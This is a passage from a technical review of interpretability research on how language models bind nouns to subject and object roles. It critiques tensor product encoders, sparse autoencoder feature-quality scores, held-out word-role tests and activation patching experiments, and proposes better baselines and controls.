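| Changing the subject moves the vector by the same amount in every sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Respond to *doctor* in either role | Can respond to *doctor* in one role only | Can respond to *doctor* in one role only |
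| Vector for a pair withheld from the analysis | Predictable, because the role makes no difference | Unpredictable | Predictable from the word and the role |

Under systematic binding, a probe for the subject performs unbinding. It undoes W, multiplies by the subject's unbinding vector and compares the result with each noun's filler vector. Each step is linear, so the probe is linear. Separate codes allow an equally good probe. If the 159 pair vectors are linearly independent, as they ordinarily would be in a space of thousands of dimensions, a linear readout can give 1 for subject–doctor and 0 for every other pair.

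Zhang and McCoy built their subject and object probes from a single TPE in this way. They suggest that the probes' success may mean that probes for different roles draw on shared word representations. That doesn't follow when the filler vectors have 128 or more entries, because the same construction would also work on a network with separate codes.

Analogies are even less informative. Replacing *actor* with *doctor* as the subject changes an additive vector by s(doctor) − s(actor), whatever the verb and object are. Under the words-only account, this change is also constant, even though "the doctor will see the lawyer" and "the lawyer will see the doctor" have the same vector. Zhang and McCoy tested for such constant changes with their groups of four sentences, using three of the vectors to predict the fourth. They count the correct sentence as ranked first if no other sentence is strictly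 closer to the predicted vector, so a pure words-only code would pass despite producing a tie between the two word orders.

An SAE with one perfect feature for each label would show that the vector can be split into 159 parts. But the features would form a flat list, which would not show whether the parts for subject–doctor and object–doctor have anything in common. Edits that subtract one pair's vector and add another's have the same limitation, because they work just as well when the two vectors are unrelated.

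Researchers can distinguish systematic binding from separate codes only by testing a TPE on a pair withheld from fitting. For example, they could fit the TPE to sentences in which the doctor is sometimes the object but never the subject, then test it on sentences with the doctor as subject. If the network uses systematic binding, the TPE can learn the *doctor* vector from sentences with the doctor as object, and what the subject role does to a noun from sentences with other subjects. If the network uses separate codes, data about other pairs can't show where subject–doctor lies, and the best guess is the average subject vector.

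The words-only account also predicts success on withheld pairs, because on that account the doctor is represented the same way as subject and as object. Success on withheld pairs therefore supports binding only if the score depends on getting the roles right or other evidence shows that the vector distinguishes them.

A TPE's failure is harder to interpret than its success, because a TPE with long filler vectors can fit all the training sentences and still assign subject–doctor the wrong vector, even if the network's own vectors are systematic. McCoy and colleagues reduce this risk with a penalty during fitting that pushes unneeded dimensions of the filler and role vectors to zero. With fewer dimensions, the TPE can't give every pair an independent vector and has to reuse what it has learned about each word and role.

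## Sparse autoencoder features scored against the labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) processes a vector x in two steps. Its encoder gives every feature in the dictionary an activation, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from the features whose activations are above zero:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here z is the list of activations, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and each column of W_dec is the vector that one feature contributes. Standard training uses no concept labels. It minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation, which leaves most features at zero for any given input.

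Researchers usually work out what a sparse autoencoder feature stands for by reading the passages on which it is most active. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, did this by hand for two sets of features, one of 155 and one of 65, because they found that language models annotated syntactic features poorly. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that the usual procedures assume every feature has a meaning. When the syntactic roles in a dataset are already labelled, researchers can score features against those labels instead of guessing what they stand for.

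### Ground truth from names and board games

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, took their ground truth from prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which a model should complete with "Mary". They described each prompt by the repeated name (John, the subject), the other name (Mary, the indirect object) and which name came first.

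Before testing any SAE, the researchers checked that GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, organises its vectors by these attributes. They computed a vector for each attribute value by averaging over all prompts with that value and subtracting the overall average, as in the additive model for SVO sentences. Sums of three such vectors were accurate enough for the model to do the task. When the researchers swapped one of these vectors for another, the model gave the intended answer more than 80% of the time. Edits using SAEs trained on the same prompts worked less well despite changing more features, and SAEs trained on general web text often needed changes to 32 or more features.

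An SAE can also miss a role that the network stores and uses. At one attention head whose vectors encode both the subject and indirect-object names, the SAEs reliably found features for indirect objects but few for subjects, although the model used both. The subject vectors were slightly shorter, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank the indirect-object vectors, the SAEs found more subject features.

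*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used networks trained on transcripts of chess and Othello. The ground truth was the state of the board, with 768 possible facts for chess (such as a knight on f3) and 128 for Othello. For each fact, they found the feature that detected it with the highest F1, a score that combines precision (the share of a feature's detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it detects). Coverage is the average of these best scores over all the facts.

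The best SAEs reached a coverage of 0.48 for chess and 0.52 for Othello, while linear probes reached 0.98 and 0.99, so the SAEs missed much of the information that the probes recovered. SAEs trained on the same networks with random weights reached only 0.11 and 0.27.

Karvonen and colleagues thought comparable measures would be difficult to develop for natural language. Zhang and McCoy cite both papers as their model and avoid the difficulty by writing the sentences themselves. *Position* (2025) recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, which is their usual purpose, and a probe is simpler for known ones. Scoring SAE features against known SVO labels is still useful because it helps show how far to trust SAEs elsewhere.

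### Three ways to get the features

Zhang and McCoy compared three SAEs for each of their six models.

The top-k SAE learns without labels. For each vector, it keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. During training, the researchers restarted features that had never become active. They found that frequent restarts were essential to get features that matched labels such as subject–doctor.

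The supervised SAE has exactly 159 features, and the researchers assign each one to a label before training. They add a cross-entropy term to the loss, which compares the encoder's scores with the correct labels:

L_sup = −Σ ỹⱼ log softmax(a)ⱼ.

Here a is the list of scores before the ReLU, and softmax converts them into proportions that sum to 1. The target ỹ is 1/3 for each of the sentence's three labels and 0 for the other 156. This term pushes the scores of absent labels below zero, and the ReLU then outputs zero for them, so the researchers set the usual sparsity penalty to zero. The encoder is in effect a linear probe for all 159 labels at once, and its success is the same kind of evidence as a probe's.

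The constructed SAE is built directly from a TPE and needs no further training. Its encoder scores the subject–doctor feature by unbinding the subject, as a probe built from a TPE does, and taking the dot product of the result with the *doctor* filler vector. The decoder is the pseudoinverse of the encoder. This construction doesn't guarantee sparse features. For example, when the doctor is the subject, the subject–lawyer feature is inactive only if the dot product of the *doctor* and *lawyer* vectors is zero or negative.

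Zhang and McCoy conclude that tensor product structure can explain why SAEs work on these vectors. But the same construction, like the probes built from a TPE, would also work on a network with separate codes.

### What feature quality measures

To score a feature for a label, Zhang and McCoy ask how often it ranks a sentence with the label above a sentence without it:

quality = P(a⁺ > a⁻) + ½ P(a⁺ = a⁻),

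where a⁺ is the feature's activation on a random sentence with the label and a⁻ its activation on a random sentence without it. Perfect ranking scores 100%. A feature that never becomes active scores 50%, because every comparison is a tie. The table gives the average quality for each SAE, along with the size of the top-k dictionaries.

| Model | Top-k: features in dictionary | Top-k: features kept (k) | Quality, top-k | Quality, supervised | Quality, constructed |
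|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 1,024 | 8 | 72.52% | 99.99% | 99.77% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 1,024 | 8 | 92.63% | 97.26% | 99.98% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 1,024 | 32 | 80.84% | 99.40% | 99.53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 64 | 94.11% | 99.78% | 94.92% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 2,048 | 128 | 93.97% | 99.85% | 99.32% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,024 | 128 | 97.94% | 99.45% | 99.92% |

These percentages make the detectors look more reliable than they are, because each subject or object label applies to only 1.3% of sentences. In the test portion, about 38 sentences have the doctor as subject and about 2,926 do not. At 99% quality, an average positive sentence ranks below about 29 negatives, or 1% of them. A cutoff at the middle-ranked positive sentence would therefore select about 19 correct sentences and 29 wrong ones.

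The measure is also a weak test of syntactic roles. Suppose a feature responds to *doctor* in either role. In the full dataset, 29,260 sentences do not have the doctor as subject, and 380 of these have the doctor as object. The feature ranks the positives above all the other negatives and ties with those 380, so its quality for subject–doctor is

1 − ½ × 380 / 29,260 = 99.35%.

Features for verbs need no role information and can reach 100%. An SAE that recorded only which words were present could therefore average about 99.37% over the 159 labels, a figure that follows from the counts but is not in the paper. Every top-k score in the table is lower, so those scores are no evidence that the features distinguish subjects from objects. ModernBERT's supervised score of 99.99% and several of the other supervised and constructed scores are evidence of that distinction. Scores below 99.37% don't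 show that role information is missing, because other ranking errors also lower the average.

The problem would have shown up in F1 scores. The feature for *doctor* in either role is active in 765 sentences, but *doctor* is the subject in only 385 of them, so its F1 would be 0.67, compared with 1 for a true subject–doctor feature. Another solution would be to keep the ranking measure but limit the negatives to sentences with *doctor* as the object. The score of the either-role feature would then fall to about 50%.

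### How the top-k features got their labels

Top-k features don't come with labels, so Zhang and McCoy score each feature against all 159 labels on the training sentences, assign it the best-fitting one and measure how well that label fits on the test sentences. The separate test set prevents a lucky match in training from inflating the score. But the method assumes that every feature should receive a label, even if none describes it well, and Liu and Deng criticise this assumption.

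They then average over features rather than labels, so an SAE whose features all followed the five verbs could score 100% without representing a single subject or object. Coverage, as Karvonen and colleagues define it, averages over labels, so a label without a good feature lowers the score. The difference matters most for top-k SAEs, since the other two have a feature for every label. If a top-k SAE had features for objects but not for subjects, as happened with the names in GPT-2, the average over features might not show it.

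A low average is also ambiguous. A feature active only for "the doctor will see…" would detect 77 of the 385 subject–doctor sentences and score 60% for that label, even though it would clearly distinguish the doctor's role. Makelov and colleagues allowed for such cases by also testing combinations of attributes as interpretations. Inactive features could also lower the average. If half of an SAE's features were never active and the rest averaged 95%, the overall score would be 72.5%, almost exactly ModernBERT's result.

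The language models' top-k scores are higher than most of the embedding models', but the researchers chose the SAEs differently. For the embedding models, they chose the SAEs that best balanced sparsity and reconstruction. For the language models, from 40 training runs, they kept the SAEs with the highest feature quality on the evaluation sentences. The labels therefore influenced the choice of these nominally unsupervised SAEs, which may explain part of the language models' advantage.

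The language-model SAEs are also much less sparse than the labels, with 64 or 128 features active for a sentence that has three labels. In the GPT-OSS-20B SAE, 128 of 1,024 features are active for each sentence, so the average feature is active for one sentence in eight, while a given noun is the subject of only one in 77. This SAE still has the highest top-k quality because the measure depends only on the order of the activations. Many of its features probably respond weakly to sentences without their assigned label.

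Zhang and McCoy also include no baseline such as an SAE trained on a network with random weights. Makelov and colleagues showed why a baseline matters. They fixed some SAEs' decoder vectors at random values, and these SAEs worked about as well for editing the model's behaviour as the SAEs trained on general web text.

### Why the SAEs rebuild vectors better than the TPE

The constructed SAEs rebuild the language models' vectors far more accurately than the TPEs they come from.

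| Model | R², TPE | R², constructed SAE | R², supervised SAE | R², top-k SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.940 | 0.929 | 0.968 | 0.980 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.916 | 0.968 | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.900 | 0.916 | 0.965 | 0.979 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.705 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.971 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.644 | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.984 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.742 | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.990 |

The TPE receives only the three labels and adds a fixed contribution for each, while the SAE receives the vector it has to rebuild and can adjust each activation to match. Suppose a language model produced a longer vector for unusual sentences, such as one in which a student teaches a professor. The SAE could match the extra length by raising its activations, but the TPE could not, because its contribution for each label doesn't depend on the other two.

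Zhang and McCoy suggest that constructed SAEs generally reconstruct vectors less well than trained ones because a word–role pair in a TPE is either present or absent, while each feature in an SAE has a continuous weight. But constructed SAEs also have continuous activations, so this contrast explains the gap between TPEs and SAEs better than it explains the differences among SAEs.

Without its ReLU, the constructed SAE would return the part of each vector that lies in the space spanned by its 159 encoder directions, apart from a constant offset. Its R² would then be high whenever the vectors vary almost entirely within that space, whether or not each one is a sum of three fixed parts. With the ReLU, an R² above 0.98 still implies that the language models' vectors for these sentences vary mostly within a space of at most 159 dimensions, out of several thousand. This describes the vectors'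 geometry, but the TPE's score of 0.64 to 0.74 better measures how much the three labels explain.

### Grammatical features in other sentences

Hanna and Mueller found features for a role itself, regardless of which word fills it. They studied openings such as "After the politician signed the bill", where *the bill* could be the object of *signed* or the subject of what follows ("was…"). In Pythia-70m, a small open model, one feature was most active on objects and nouns after prepositions, and another on the subjects of embedded clauses. They read the vectors at individual words. At the full stop of an SVO sentence, a feature that only detected the presence of a subject would be constant, because every sentence has one. The 159 labels don't include that concept.

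Activating the subject features at the final noun, switching off the object features and adjusting the features that mark the end of a clause reversed the model's usual preference, so that it favoured the reading with *the bill* as subject. The same intervention on random features had no effect. In unaltered ambiguous sentences, features for both readings were active at once, so the model had not settled on a single role. The sets of 155 and 65 features did not accurately reproduce the full model's behaviour, so they were only part of the mechanism. Gemma-2-2b, a larger model from Google, also made little use of its role features when it answered questions about the completed sentences.

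SAEs can miss grammatical structure that other methods find. *Priors in Time* (2025) examined misleading sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which *man* is the verb. Clusters of SAE activations matched the misleading reading. A method that separates the slowly changing part of a model's vectors from the new information at each word recovered the correct reading.

In *From Correlation to Cause*, the independent researcher Caleb Munigety (2026) trained an SAE on GPT-2 Small's vectors at the end of prompts like the one about Mary and John. Some of its features are the closest match to a label such as subject–doctor, because they were much more active when a particular name was the indirect object than when it was the subject. But at that point the indirect object is also the word the model is about to produce, so a feature for "Mary as indirect object" could equally be a feature for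 "Mary comes next".

Munigety also removed these features, which weakened the model's preference for the correct name. With fifteen removed at once, the model still chose correctly in 98% of prompts. Those fifteen features accounted for 31% of the variation in the vectors, compared with 99.7% for the whole SAE. Features that distinguished more sharply between a name's two roles tended to affect the model's answer less (r = −0.56). The evidence comes from one small model and 16 names, but it is a reason not to treat a feature's quality score as a measure of its importance.

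## Words tested in roles they were withheld from

Both 2026 papers test a Tensor Product Encoder (TPE) on word–role pairs withheld from its training data. For example, the training data might include *professor* as an object in hundreds of sentences but never as a subject, and the TPE must then predict the network's vector for "the professor will help the chef". Accurate predictions are evidence that the network combines words and roles by a general rule (systematic binding) rather than using a separate code for each pair.

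The researchers withhold the pair only from the TPE. The language model was trained on many sentences in which professors do things, and the researchers don't retrain it. The experiment therefore tests how the model arranges its vectors for combinations that were in its training data, and a good result doesn't show that the model could handle a new combination.

### Seven nouns missing from each slot

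Zhang and McCoy withheld seven nouns from the subject slot (*professor*, *artist*, *ambassador*, *coach*, *gardener*, *musician* and *referee*) and seven others from the object slot (*secretary*, *engineer*, *barber*, *drummer*, *linguist*, *physicist* and *technician*). They withheld no verbs, because a verb in this dataset has only one role.

This leaves 70 × 5 × 70 = 24,500 sentences without a withheld pair, split into 19,600 for training, 2,450 for validation and 2,450 for testing. The other 5,145 sentences contain at least one withheld pair each and form the generalization set. The TPE can learn how a noun's subject and object vectors are related only from the 63 nouns that appear in both slots during training. The table also gives the scores from Zhang and McCoy's main experiment, in which they fitted TPEs to the same models' vectors without withholding any pairs.

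| Model | R², main experiment | R², familiar pairs | R², withheld pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.940 | 0.968 | 0.959 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.916 | 0.988 | 0.960 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.900 | 0.962 | 0.935 |
| Mean | 0.918 | 0.973 | 0.951 |

The fit drops by only about 0.02 on average from familiar to withheld pairs, but the unexplained variation rises from 2.7% to 4.9%, and for EmbeddingGemma it more than triples. The test covers only embedding models, and the TPEs fit the language models much less well in the main experiment.

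Most of the generalization sentences are also fairly easy. Only 7 × 5 × 7 = 245 of the 5,145 contain two withheld pairs. In the rest, one noun is in a familiar role, so the TPE has to generalize to only one withheld pair.

Zhang and McCoy give no score for a fallback that ignores the unseen pair and uses the average subject or object vector. A rough calculation suggests it would do badly. Assuming the vectors are sums of unrelated codes and the withheld nouns are typical, the fallback would score about 0.45 if verbs contributed nothing to the variation, and would reach 0.95 only if verbs accounted for about 90% of it. Purely separate codes are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

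It is harder to rule out a mixture in which each noun contributes a large vector that is the same in either role, plus a small memorised vector for the particular role. The TPE could learn the large part from the familiar role and score well without predicting the small part. Probes trained on ModernBERT and EmbeddingGemma identified the subject in more than 99% of test sentences, compared with the 50.6% possible from words alone, so these models do store roles. But a probe can succeed even when the difference between roles accounts for very little of the variation that R² measures.

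*A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026) proposes counting an improvement as evidence for binding only if it exceeds what several controls produce, including one that uses the wrong role. A researcher could apply the wrong-role control to the SVO sentences by giving the TPE *professor* as an object when it is actually the subject. If R² barely fell, the score of 0.951 would be weak evidence that the representations encode roles.

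The scores on familiar pairs are also puzzling, because they are higher than the main experiment's for all three models, even though the main experiment used the same settings and about 4,000 more training sentences. Even the scores on withheld pairs are higher, so the original TPEs can't have been the best available fits. The gap between the two experiments (0.055 on average) is more than twice the drop from familiar to withheld pairs, so it is risky to interpret a drop that small.

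### Guessing by elimination

McCoy and colleagues used two-clause sentences such as "the doctor helped the baker, and the spy helped the poet", which have four noun slots. They withheld 10 of the 80 nouns from each slot, and no noun from more than one slot. They tested the TPE separately on sentences with one, two, three and four withheld noun–slot pairs. Both clauses of a test sentence had the same verb, probably so that the verb gave no hint about which clause a noun belonged to. They counted the TPE's approximation of a period vector as successful if a decoder trained on the language model's real vectors could recover the whole sentence from it.

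Exact recovery is a demanding measure, but elimination can produce some correct answers without any systematic binding. Suppose that *doctor* as first subject and *poet* as second object are both withheld in the sentence above. The familiar pairs place *baker* and *spy*, leaving two nouns and two empty slots. There are two ways to fill the slots, so a guess is right half the time. With n withheld pairs, the first leftover noun can go into any of n slots, the next into any of n − 1, and so on, which gives

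n × (n − 1) × … × 1 = n!

arrangements. Only one is correct, so the best possible accuracy without systematic binding is 1/n!.

| Withheld pairs in the sentence | Possible arrangements | Baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 16.7% |
| 4 | 24 | 4.2% |

With one withheld pair, the baseline is 100%, because the only leftover noun must go into the only empty slot. A perfect score on those sentences would therefore not be evidence of binding. Only the results for two or more withheld pairs are informative.

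The baseline favors the rival account by assuming that the TPE always places the familiar words correctly and also conveys which words are left over. A network could meet the second condition by storing a systematic list of its words alongside separate codes for the pairs, much like the mixture that R² can't exclude. Beating 1/n! is therefore better evidence of binding than a high R². A weaker baseline, in which the decoder picks each missing noun at random from the 80, would be only 1 in 6,400 for two withheld pairs, and almost any result would beat it.

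### Results from seven language models

At the middle layer, the TPEs beat the baseline by a wide margin for all seven language models. Results were similar at the other depths, except that accuracy at the first layer was sometimes at or below the baseline. McCoy and colleagues don't require a TPE to beat the baseline for every number of withheld pairs. They reason that noise could explain a failure, but only systematic binding could plausibly explain a score clearly above the baseline.

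They used one fixed sentence pattern in this experiment, although elsewhere they varied the syntax to separate grammar from word order. In varied sentences, a noun withheld as the subject could still appear in the subject's position with another role, for example after a preposition. If the network's vectors depended partly on position, those sentences would give the TPE information about the noun–subject pair that was meant to be withheld. A fixed pattern prevents this, but success could then reflect binding to positions just as well as binding to grammatical roles.

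The TPEs succeeded only with a penalty on unnecessary dimensions. The quantity that training minimises is

L = L_MSE + λ‖F‖₂,₁ + λ‖R‖₂,₁,

where L_MSE is the mean squared reconstruction error, F holds the word vectors and R the role vectors. Each column of F is one word's vector, and each row collects a single dimension across all the words. The expression ‖F‖₂,₁ is the sum of the lengths of the rows. It falls when a whole row becomes zero, so training tends to drop dimensions that don't earn their place. The number λ sets how strongly the penalty counts.

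McCoy and colleagues chose λ using three of the models, on examples with five withheld pairs.

| Model | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27b | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.00 | 0.86 |

Their table labels these results "Sentences", but the two-clause sentences have only four noun slots. The scores must come from the lists of five nouns that the researchers also studied, where the baseline is 1/120, or 0.8%. This fits their description of the method, in which they selected λ on lists and reused it for sentences, so no sentence with a withheld pair influenced the choice of λ.

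The scores without the penalty understate how often individual words are right, because one wrong word makes the whole list count as wrong. But if errors on the five words were independent, an accuracy that rounds to 0.00 would still mean that each word had less than a 35% chance of being right. The accuracy of 0.86 with the penalty would mean a chance of about 97% per word.

The penalty can only help if the network's vectors have regularities for the TPE to reuse, so needing it doesn't invalidate the result. Without the penalty, a failure could easily have been mistaken for a lack of binding. Zhang and McCoy describe no such penalty, and their embedding-model TPEs generalized anyway. The two results don't conflict, because Zhang and McCoy's measure doesn't require exact recovery and most of their sentences contain only one withheld pair.

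McCoy and colleagues also ran the test on GPT-OSS-20b as it rewrote sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. They replaced the model's own vectors for the input with TPEs at every layer. The sentences had six noun slots, as in "The librarian behind the painter who advised the reporter encouraged the magician…". On the validation examples, which had two withheld pairs, accuracy was 1.00 for all three tasks, even without the penalty. Arithmetic was the exception among the six tasks they tried. Its accuracy with the penalty was 0.43, below the 0.50 that elimination alone allows.

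The results for the three grammar tasks are encouraging because the language model produces the answers without a specially trained decoder. But GPT-OSS has a separate vector for each token, and a vector's place in the sequence may reveal which slot its word fills. The 1/n! baseline doesn't account for this. The period vector is a harder test of binding because all four nouns and their slots have to fit into one vector.

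### Checking the method on known codes

To check that success depends on systematic binding, McCoy and colleagues built two kinds of network whose codes they knew in advance. In one, the encoder was an explicit tensor product representation. In the other, the encoder gave each pair of letter and position an unrelated random vector and encoded a list by adding the vectors for its pairs. They trained decoders to copy lists of letters from these encodings, and both kinds of network copied more than 99% of lists correctly in all ten repetitions.

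The encoders were left at their random starting values because training might have pushed the separate vectors into a systematic arrangement. When the TPEs had seen every pair in training, they approximated both kinds of encoder well. When some pairs were withheld, the TPEs generalized strongly for the systematic encoder but failed completely for the one with separate vectors.

The first result confirms that a good fit on familiar pairs can't establish binding, even when the network can do its task. The second shows that the TPE's own structure can't produce success on withheld pairs when the network has no regularities for it to find. But the check covers only the two extremes, and a third encoder that combined a shared code for each letter with separate codes for the pairs would have tested whether elimination works as well in practice as the 1/n! baseline assumes.

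### Role probes on unfamiliar nouns

Researchers can also withhold a noun from a probe altogether. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell whether a noun was the agent or the patient, then tested them on a pair of nouns absent from the training sentences. The material included actives, passives and relative clauses, and each noun appeared in both roles and in both the first and second position, so the probes couldn't rely on word order. They were almost always right on the full vectors of three models, one Qwen and two Gemma.

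If "doctor" as agent and "doctor" as patient had unrelated codes, a probe trained on other nouns would have no basis for telling them apart. The probe's success is therefore evidence that a role is represented partly the same way across words. It is weaker evidence that words and roles are bound together. If the probe is applied to the vector at the noun itself, adding a general "agent" vector to the noun's own vector would be enough for it to succeed, because the representation would not need to record which of the two nouns is the agent.

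The same probes did worse than a random control when they were given only the small part of the vector whose directions correspond to vocabulary words. Dawlah and colleagues call this part the workspace, and earlier work found that it accounts for 6–7% of the variation. A vector can thus have one component that lists words but carries little linearly readable information about their roles, and other components that carry that information. The mixture of codes is therefore a practical concern for tests based on R².

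### When the network itself has never met the pair

Experiments that withhold combinations from the network have often had much worse results. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) reviews several, including experiments on SCAN, a 2018 dataset of navigation commands by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni. The networks were nearly perfect on a random selection of new commands, but did very poorly when they had to combine words they had learned in isolation. A follow-up study that rearranged familiar words into new phrases, such as "jump around right", found considerably more evidence of systematic generalization, but still concluded that the networks didn't learn compositionally.

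COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen introduced in 2020, comes closest to the SVO experiments. It requires networks to convert English sentences into representations of their meaning. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues recount in their 2026 paper that networks trained on *hedgehog* only as a subject often made errors when it appeared as an object. One would expect this failure if the networks used separate codes, and it seems to contradict the success of TPEs on withheld pairs.

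McCoy and colleagues suggest that both findings could be true if networks develop systematic representations only for combinations they encounter in training. Training would then have arranged subject–professor and object–professor in a regular way because both appeared in the training data, but would have done nothing to put object–hedgehog, which was withheld, in the right place. They support this with the example of word2vec and the missing word *queen*.

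The example shows only that a system can have systematic vectors without being able to extend them. Word2vec is a lookup table, but a language model computes the vector for a new sentence with the same weights it uses for familiar ones, so one might expect some of the regularity to carry over. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether their explanation applies to such networks. Alternatively, the network may represent the hedgehog correctly as the object, but a later stage of processing may fail to use that representation.

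Researchers could separate these explanations by withholding object–hedgehog from both the network and the TPE, then comparing the network's vector for a sentence containing that pair with the TPE's prediction. If the vector were far from the prediction, the fault would lie in how the network represents the new combination. If it were close but the network still gave the wrong answer, the fault would lie in later processing. This experiment is difficult to set up with large language models because their training text already contains most common nouns in both roles.

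## Editing a vector to change the subject or object

A probe or a Tensor Product Encoder (TPE) can succeed on information that the network never uses. To learn whether the information matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) takes as an axiom that a component is influential for a task only if intervening on it meaningfully alters the model's behavior on that task.

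### Patching and constituent surgery

Activation patching copies a vector from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model reads "the doctor will see the lawyer" and then has to name who will do the seeing. The researcher first runs the model on the same prompt with *actor* in place of *doctor* and saves the vectors. They then run the *doctor* prompt and replace the vector at one token and one layer with its saved counterpart. If the answer changes from *doctor* to *actor*, the vector at that token and layer carried information that the model used. Repeating this for every token and layer shows where that information is.

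A patch carries over everything that differs between the two runs, so the researcher needs no theory of how the vector stores it. Constituent surgery, which Paul Soulos, McCoy and two colleagues introduced in 2020, does depend on such a theory. It uses a fitted TPE to predict what each word–role pair contributes, then subtracts one contribution and adds another:

h′ = h − W vec(f_doctor ⊗ r_subject) + W vec(f_actor ⊗ r_subject).

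The fixed vector b cancels out. The edit generally changes every entry in the vector, so it doesn't require the subject to have entries of its own.

The small grids used earlier to illustrate binding can show how surgery swaps two nouns.

| Step | Grid after the step |
|---|---|
| Start with "the doctor sees the lawyer" | [1 0; 1 1] |
| Subtract doctor ⊗ subject, [1 0; 0 0] | [0 0; 1 1] |
| Subtract lawyer ⊗ object, [0 0; 1 1] | [0 0; 0 0] |
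| Add lawyer ⊗ subject, [0 0; 1 0] | [0 0; 1 0] |
| Add doctor ⊗ object, [1 1; 0 0] | [1 1; 1 0] |

The last grid is exactly the code for "the lawyer sees the doctor". A real vector also contains whatever the TPE failed to capture, and surgery leaves that part alone. If ĥ is the TPE's prediction for a sentence, the edited vector is

h′ = ĥ_new + (h_old − ĥ_old).

The part in brackets still comes from the old sentence. It accounts for about 36% of the variation in OLMo-2-13B's final-layer period vectors, where the TPE's R² was 0.644. The edit can still work if the network makes little use of this part. If the edit fails, the cause may be this part rather than an error in how the TPE represents the roles.

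### Patches built from a TPE

Zhang and McCoy tested patching on OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Their source prompt is "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with *linguist*. The destination prompt has *actor* in place of *linguist*. They patched one token at one layer at a time and computed a restoration score, which measures how far the patch moves the model's behaviour towards its behaviour on the source prompt. The patch worked at the subject noun in early layers and at the final token in late layers.

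They then trained a TPE for each layer and repeated the experiment with patches built from the TPE's predictions. The two sets of scores were almost identical.

| Model | Correlation between the two sets of scores | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.9998 | 0.00098 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99999 | 0.00052 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99991 | 0.00135 |

Zhang and McCoy take this as evidence that the model's behaviour depends on the structure the TPE describes.

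The correlations are less impressive than they look. OLMo-2-13B has 40 layers, so 14 tokens give 560 scores, and most of them are probably near zero because only a few tokens matter at any depth. For example, patching the opening *the* can't have any effect, because it comes before the prompts first differ and so has the same vector in both. Two methods that agree on a few large scores and many zeros will correlate strongly. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so it would be perfect even if every TPE-built patch had half the effect of the corresponding ordinary patch.

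The mean difference is better evidence. For OLMo-2-13B, the differences add up to about 0.55 over all 560 scores. Even if that total fell on just 40 scores, one per layer, they would be off by an average of only 0.014 on a scale where 1 normally means full restoration. The two methods therefore agree where patching has an effect.

It is less clear that the TPE is responsible for the agreement. Zhang and McCoy give this formula for the constructed vector:

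h_destination = h_source − W vec((f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject).

It starts from the model's real vector for the source prompt and estimates the vector for the destination prompt. But an ordinary patch puts the source vector into the destination run. If the researchers put the constructed vector into that same run, a perfect TPE would restore the vector that was already there, so the patch would change nothing. A TPE that predicted no difference would reproduce the ordinary patch exactly. On this reading, near-perfect agreement with the ordinary patch would mean that the TPE had contributed almost nothing.

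The formula's labels may be reversed, or Zhang and McCoy may have inserted the constructed vectors into the source run. In either case, the whole effect of the patch would have to come from the TPE, and the agreement would be strong evidence for their conclusion. It is unclear from the paper's description which procedure they used.

A single TPE per layer, with only subject, verb and object as roles, predicts the same difference between *linguist* and *actor* at every token. The real difference is zero at the opening *the* and presumably large at the noun itself. One prediction can't match both, so either the TPEs also received information about the token, which the paper doesn't mention, or their predictions had little effect on the scores.

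As a simple control, the researchers could build the patch for a third noun, such as *chef*, without running the model on a prompt that contains that noun. If the model then output *chef*, the predicted difference must have caused the change.

### A prompt that requires the role

Even if the TPE accounted for the whole result, the prompt doesn't test whether the model represents which noun is the subject. The prompt's second sentence repeats *student*, so the right answer is the noun that has appeared only once. The prompts about Mary and John allow the same shortcut. A model could complete the sentence correctly from a list of the words so far, without any record of their roles.

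The edit doesn't test this either. Words only, separate codes and systematic binding all predict that replacing *linguist* with *actor* will succeed.

A better test would use the same two nouns in both prompts and repeat neither of them:

- Source: "the linguist will see the student. the one who will see the other is the"
- Destination: "the student will see the linguist. the one who will see the other is the"

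The researcher would edit a vector from a position after both nouns, such as the first full stop, by subtracting and adding four pairs as in the table of grids. If the vector stored only words, the four terms would cancel and the answer would stay the same. If the answer changed to the other noun, that would show that the model uses information about which noun is in which slot. The model could still pass by always naming the first noun, so the set would also need passives such as "the student will be seen by the linguist", where the right answer is the second noun.

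A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the vector at the full stop might encode the roles correctly while the model's answer depends on the vectors at the nouns. Chauhan and colleagues found that replacing the vector at a prompt's first full stop had little effect on Gemma's answers.

### Replacing nouns in period vectors

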